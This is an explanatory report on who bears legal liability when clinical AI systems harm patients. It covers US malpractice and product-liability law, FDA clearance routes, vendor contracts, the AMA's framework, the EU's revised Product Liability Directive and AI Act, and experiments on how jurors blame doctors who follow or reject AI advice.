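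A claim can fail because causation can't be proved, even when the carelessness is obvious. Suppose a model misses sepsis in 100 patients, and the delay in treatment raises the number of deaths from 20 to 25. The chance that the delay caused any particular death is 5/25, or 20%. Courts usually require a patient's family to show that the error more likely than not caused the death, so all 25 families could lose, even though the delay caused five of the deaths. Some states avoid this result by allowing damages for a lost chance of survival.

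### The developer

Patients can also sue a manufacturer for a defective product, and they may not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it isn't a tangible object. In one case outside medicine, a court dismissed a claim partly on the ground that algorithms aren't products. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court let a claim continue over a confusing screen that had led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

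Most states also require patients to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. A wrong output alone doesn't show this, and patients rarely have access to the model. They may find it easier to challenge the choice of label than the model's inner workings. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with chronic conditions as the label, the same hospital data produced a much fairer care-management model. That result looks a lot like evidence of a safer design, but no court seems to have considered such an argument yet.

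Mello and Guha give two reasons why HeartWise escaped the negligence claim: its licence left final decisions to the doctors, and it wasn't a health care provider under Alabama law. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions only the licence. But the court revived a fraud claim over HeartWise's website. The family had read the site before booking, and the company's brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". In court, HeartWise described the same programme as a screening tool that didn't diagnose anything. A developer's advertising can therefore expose it to a claim that its licence doesn't prevent.

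The Sampson case is one of very few. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying, some outside health care and most about ordinary software. In October 2025, an executive at The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented American malpractice case centred on AI. The lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system may change that. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a 2026 legal outlook, still finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. The lack of cases is weak evidence that injuries are rare, because settlements produce no ruling and many patients never learn that a model was involved.

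### What FDA clearance changes

Federal law can block some injury claims in state courts, a doctrine called pre-emption. It mainly protects makers of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally can't use state law to demand more of such a device than the FDA did. Nearly all AI devices instead reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which usually gives their makers no such protection.

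A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on sale. Medical Economics reports that in *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether De Novo authorisation could block broad injury claims. The case didn't involve AI, but IDx-DR entered the market through De Novo. If courts generally accepted that the authorisation blocks such claims, patients could lose claims against the makers of some of the most novel systems.

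Other software never goes to the FDA. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

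Models that read mammograms or chest X-rays are therefore devices, while an additive model of pneumonia risk whose curves a doctor can read might not be. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions remains more likely to count as a device because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

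The fourth condition relies on the clinician to catch the model's errors, and it will probably make it easier to blame the clinician for any that are missed. It requires only that a clinician could review the reasons. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that this isn't enough, since clinicians followed a biased model even when heat maps showed what it was using. A language model can also give fluent reasons that have little to do with how it produced its answer.

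### Contracts

The contract between a developer and a hospital can decide who eventually pays, through an indemnification clause in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They think hospitals can get such terms because many developers are competing for contracts and patient data. A large health system probably can, but a small rural hospital may have to sign whatever the developer offers.

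A clause that makes the buyer responsible for every clinical decision appeals to vendors but may deter buyers. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, told TechNation that many companies agree placing all liability on users "will kill the market".

Some malpractice insurers cover only FDA-approved uses of AI, according to Medical Economics. A doctor who uses a general chatbot for a diagnosis could therefore have to pay any damages personally.

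### The AMA's framework and the request for a shield

In October 2026, the AMA published a framework that gives physicians, developers and the organisations deploying AI separate responsibilities. Its main argument is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

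Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

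The case for this is strongest when a doctor has no way to notice the error. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check. It makes little sense to hold a doctor responsible for data that only the hospital's software could access.

Patients have a good reason to object to a shield for doctors, as the Sampson case shows. The court had already ended the negligence claim against HeartWise. If a shield had also protected the doctors and the clinic, Sampson's widow would have had only the fraud claim, which depended on whether her husband had relied on a website. A shield for doctors is fair to patients only if the law also gives them a workable claim against someone else. The AMA's insurance proposal would help ensure that a developer could pay, but a patient would still have to win the case.

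Developers can object that they don't control how hospitals use their products. A hospital may run a model on patients unlike those in the training data, choose a bad threshold or send alerts to the wrong person. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor performance because opaque models make flaws hard to find. Full monitoring requires both the developer's knowledge of how the model works and the hospital's knowledge of what happened to the patients.

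Doctors disagree about how much responsibility they should bear. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result, while another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

### A developer that accepted liability

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its system by contract. This suits an autonomous system, because there is no specialist to blame if it wrongly clears a patient who later loses sight. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and insure themselves against it.

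The promise is part of an agreement with the clinic, so a patient doesn't automatically get paid and may still have to prove a claim in court. The clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to refer someone whom the system flagged.

Eye screening is an unusually easy place to make such a promise. The pivotal trial gave the company a measured error rate, the disease usually progresses slowly, and another screening may catch what the first one missed. An insurer can put a price on that. Suppose the system misses 3 patients in every 100 screened, and 1 in 1,000 of those misses leads to a payout of $1 million. The expected cost is

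$$0.03 \times 0.001 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$30 \text{ per screening}$$

These payout figures are invented, but they illustrate how paying for misses gives a developer a reason to reduce them. A company selling sepsis alerts would find the same promise much harder to make, because patients can die within hours and doctors make many decisions after the alert.

### European rules from December 2026

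The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety. They can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the patient.

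The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

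Under these rules, Sampson's widow could have asked to see HeartWise's protocols and any record of how often they missed heart disease, but she would still have had to show that the software was defective. Even a model that works as described will miss some ill patients, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. Courts will have to decide how much safety patients are entitled to expect from a product with a known error rate.

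National negligence law still mostly governs claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design for human oversight, which includes making users aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

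The delay also affects patients' claims. A breach of mandatory safety rules creates a presumption that a product is defective, but until August 2028 a patient generally can't rely on a breach of these AI Act duties. The existing medical device rules still apply, though they contain much less about training data.

### Experiments on blame

Few juries have judged a doctor who used AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to imagine doing so. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had found the bleed and about 50% when the AI had missed it too. When the AI had found the bleed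 but participants learned how often its alarms were false, only about 49% sided with the patient.

That last result matters for real trials because jurors who hear only that the software found the bleed may not realise how many healthy patients it also flags. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could find the rejected alert years later. A defence lawyer would need the model's false-alarm rate at that hospital, which only local testing can supply.

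Treatment advice raises a different problem because it can depart from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts usually rely on an independent medical expert they appoint.

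Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

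| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, followed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The second and third rows are the most useful comparison because the patient got a non-standard dose in both. American participants rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. The gap was 0.76 points among German physicians but only 0.07 among other German adults, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI support seems to protect a doctor who departs from standard care, at least before American jurors and German medical experts.

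Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. The results support that, but less decisively when the AI's advice is non-standard. The researchers call following and rejecting such advice statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, about as large as the biggest effects in the table. The analysis also excluded 43% of participants, and nobody deliberated with other jurors or heard opposing experts. Participants judged only the doctor, so the study doesn't show how much they would have blamed the hospital that had made the AI system part of its routine.

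### Deferring or overruling

Liability can make clinicians weigh errors differently from their patients. Suppose a radiologist expects a missed cancer to bring her 99 times as much legal trouble as a needless recall. By the formula for decision thresholds, she protects herself by recalling anyone whose risk of cancer is above 1%. If the woman being screened thinks a miss is only ten times as bad as a needless recall, her own threshold is about 9%. If her risk is between 1% and 9%, the radiologist has a legal reason to order tests that the woman wouldn't want.

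An AI alert strengthens that incentive. Overruling it leaves a record that could sway a jury against the doctor, while accepting a false alert usually leads to an extra scan and no lawsuit. The experiments suggest that deferring to the AI is often safer for the doctor even when its advice is wrong.

Legal protection for doctors who use AI as intended could make this worse. If following the output counts as intended use and rejecting it doesn't, doctors take on legal risk when they reject an output they suspect is wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this by also protecting doctors who overrule a model and record a sensible reason.

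Holding developers liable gives them a reason to test their models and correct errors. But patients sue over missed diseases far more often than over needless tests, so liability would also encourage developers to set low thresholds, which produce more alarms. Developers might also make their models abstain more often, since a clinician who takes over an uncertain case may take over the liability too. That could protect some patients, but frequent abstention can also cause a lot of work and travel, as it did in the Thai eye clinics.

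Holding hospitals liable for a model's errors encourages them to test it locally, but can also discourage them from recording what they find. A log showing that a model missed 40 septic patients last year helps the hospital fix the problem, but a patient harmed by a later error could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. American law protects some reports to patient-safety organisations from use in court. Extending that protection to routine monitoring of AI might persuade more hospitals to look for errors, though patients would still need access to the records of their own care.

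Fear of liability can also keep useful models out of hospitals. In Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Mello says that lawyers are strongly warning clients about the risks of AI, which could lead those clients to avoid tools that would help patients. A hospital that avoids such a tool is unlikely to be sued for it, because a patient whose cancer a model would have found generally has no claim until using the model becomes part of the standard of care.
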